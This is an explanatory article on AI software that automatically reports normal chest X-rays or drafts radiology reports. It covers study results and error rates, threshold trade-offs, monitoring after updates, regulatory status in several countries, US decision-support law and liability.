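The most useful published test of the idea is Danish. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Louis Plesner and colleagues ran a commercial tool on past X-rays from four hospitals. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results at three thresholds:

| Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared | Normal X-rays correctly cleared |
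|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% |
| 2% | 52.7% |

The low miss rate in the first row is based on very few errors. *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs* (Gotkine, 2024) gives the study's size as 1,961 patients, so 0.1% of the abnormal X-rays can be no more than one or two. With one miss, the upper limit would be at least 0.24%.

The severity of the misses matters as much as their number. When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports (87.2%), it made more critical misses (2.2% compared with 1.1%), according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. Plesner says this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the software does not. Software that clears X-rays on its own therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. In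 a release from the Radiological Society of North America, Plesner says that at a stricter setting the software could have reported more than 20% of all X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. The study was retrospective, and Plesner wants a prospective test before hospitals adopt the method widely.

Setting a threshold for high sensitivity lowers specificity. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which thresholds set for autonomous use gave a sensitivity above 99% but a specificity of only 28–67%. The safety of the released reports then depends on how many patients are ill. The table assumes 10,000 X-rays, a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%.

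| Share of X-rays that are abnormal | Normal reports released | Of these, wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (a busy hospital) | 3,040 | 40 | 1 in 76 |
| 5% (health screening) | 4,755 | 5 | 1 in 951 |

The same software releases more reports in screening, and far fewer of them are wrong, so screening is the natural place to start.

"Normal" also needs a definition. A chest X-ray that would be unremarkable for an 80-year-old with lung disease may be alarming in a 20-year-old, and some changes are expected after an operation. Even a correct normal report can mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear.

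### After an update or a new scanner

A test result applies to one version of the software, used with particular machines and patients. Performance can drift when any of these changes. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between April and June 2026. Twelve went through a shorter route for modified devices, with changes that included new outputs and new patient groups. Twelve records, including one for a device that took the shorter route, refer to a plan that sets out in advance which changes the company may make and how it will test them.

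A hospital can test updated software in a few days by rerunning stored X-rays through it. Testing the software with a new scanner is harder, because the archive has no images from that scanner. The hospital also can't compare the software's reports with radiologists' reports on the released cases, because radiologists don't write any for those cases. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report on a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal.

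The larger the share of reports radiologists re-read, the sooner a problem shows up. If the software releases 100 reports a day and radiologists re-read 5% of them, they need 600 days to check 3,000. If they re-read every report after a new scanner arrives, they need 30 days. Re-reading every report for the first month, then a smaller sample permanently, would be a reasonable compromise.

### Regulatory status in December 2026

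| Product | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | US Breakthrough designation, March 2026 | Draft chest X-ray reports |
| First Read | US Breakthrough designation, June 2026 | Draft chest X-ray reports; the designation concerns four life-threatening findings |
| Harrison.ai's draft reporting software | US Breakthrough designation, November 2026 | Draft radiology reports |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | US clearance, September 2026 | Detects and locates suspected abnormalities |
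| Oxipit's chest X-ray software | European CE mark | Autonomous reports on X-rays with no abnormality |
| Vara | European CE mark, September 2026 | Autonomous reports on clearly normal screening mammograms |
| M4CXR | South Korean approval, June 2026 | Preliminary chest X-ray reports |

An FDA Breakthrough Device Designation gives a company more regular contact with the agency, flexibility in trial design where appropriate, and priority review. It does not mean the FDA has found the device safe or effective, and it does not allow the company to sell the device. The agency does not usually explain why a device qualified. According to Harrison.ai's press release, only 16% of designated devices have ever received marketing authorisation, although some of the others were designated recently and may still receive it.

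Cognita CXR is reportedly the first generative model in radiology to receive the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). According to Palmer, the FDA had authorised no draft reporting tool by late June 2026, and American practices were using such tools only in research studies approved by ethics boards. Harrison.ai's software was still investigational in November. No system that writes whole reports from images therefore appears to have US clearance. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes DeepHealth's product as detection software, although it uses a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks).

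South Korean regulators have gone further and approved M4CXR, which uses generative AI to write preliminary reports covering 41 types of normal and abnormal findings, according to *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026). In a retrospective trial at several hospitals, its rate of incorrect diagnoses was "not inferior" to that of radiologists, meaning it was not higher than theirs by more than a set margin. Kim does not give the margin. The approval is for help with interpretation, so it does not support releasing reports without a radiologist's review.

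Korean specialists are more cautious than their regulator. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), 20 chest radiologists tried KARA-CXR on X-rays from their own workplaces. The resulting position statement supports AI drafts only in health screening and only if a radiologist checks them. It opposes stand-alone use in routine practice.

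In Europe, the two autonomous products cover only normal examinations, and it is unclear whether any product that writes whole reports has a CE mark. Britain does not allow autonomous reporting because its radiation rules require a human to sign off each report, as Nash and colleagues explain. Data protection law would probably also give patients a right to opt out.

### How US law treats images and treatment advice

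American law is stricter about software that analyses images than about software that advises doctors from text. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image or signal.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
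4. The professional can independently review the basis for the advice and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A model that writes reports from X-rays fails the first condition, even if a radiologist checks every report, and so does a model that recommends surgery based on a scan. But a text model that suggests chemotherapy to an oncologist based on the radiologist's report could qualify if it shows its reasons. Hospitals could then use it without FDA review, which software that marks lung nodules would still need. Releasing the model's treatment plans unchecked would undermine the exemption, because no professional would review the basis for the advice.

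Harrison.ai has also asked the FDA to let companies with one clearance add certain new products without a fresh application, provided they monitor them after release (Carey, *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*). The petition covers imaging software for detection, diagnosis and triage. The change would bring new functions to patients sooner, but more of the evidence would come after hospitals had started using them.

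### Shortages, unnoticed harm and liability

Delay also harms patients. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report, and a projection that the country's shortfall of radiologists will reach 40% by 2028. An unread X-ray can delay a cancer diagnosis by a month, just as a wrong report can, so comparing software only with a radiologist who reads every image promptly would be unfair.

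A hospital can use software to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, which shortens the wait for the sickest patients without releasing any unchecked reports. If the software wrongly classifies a cancer as normal, a radiologist still reads the X-ray later, whereas an automatic normal report would close the case.

Clearing normal X-rays may also save less time than it seems. If software removes 20% of the X-rays and each takes half as long to read as the others, radiologists save about 11% of their reading time. The remaining work is harder, and trainees get less practice at recognising a normal chest.

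The case for unchecked reports is stronger where there is no radiologist, since the alternative may be a reading by an untrained clinician or none. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a pleural effusion and MedGemma performs as it did in Seoul. It would find 72 of the effusions, but it would also report fluid in 225 patients who have none. The reports could help a nurse or doctor choose which patients to scan with ultrasound, but a clinic that drained chests without confirming the fluid would do a great deal of harm. Such clinics also need to test the model themselves, because their patients may have more tuberculosis and their equipment may be older. Radiologists could grade a sample of the reports remotely.

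A lack of complaints is poor evidence that releasing reports without expert review is safe. A patient whose X-ray is wrongly reported as normal usually goes home, and nobody has a reason to look at the image again. The disease may come to light months later at another hospital, where staff may never connect the missed diagnosis with the software.

It is also unclear who would be responsible. Under the instructions for current products, the health professional who uses them is typically responsible for every decision, which makes little sense when no professional has seen the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital, and Nash and colleagues expect court cases to help settle this. Patients also have reservations. In a Royal College of Radiologists survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed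 autonomous AI.
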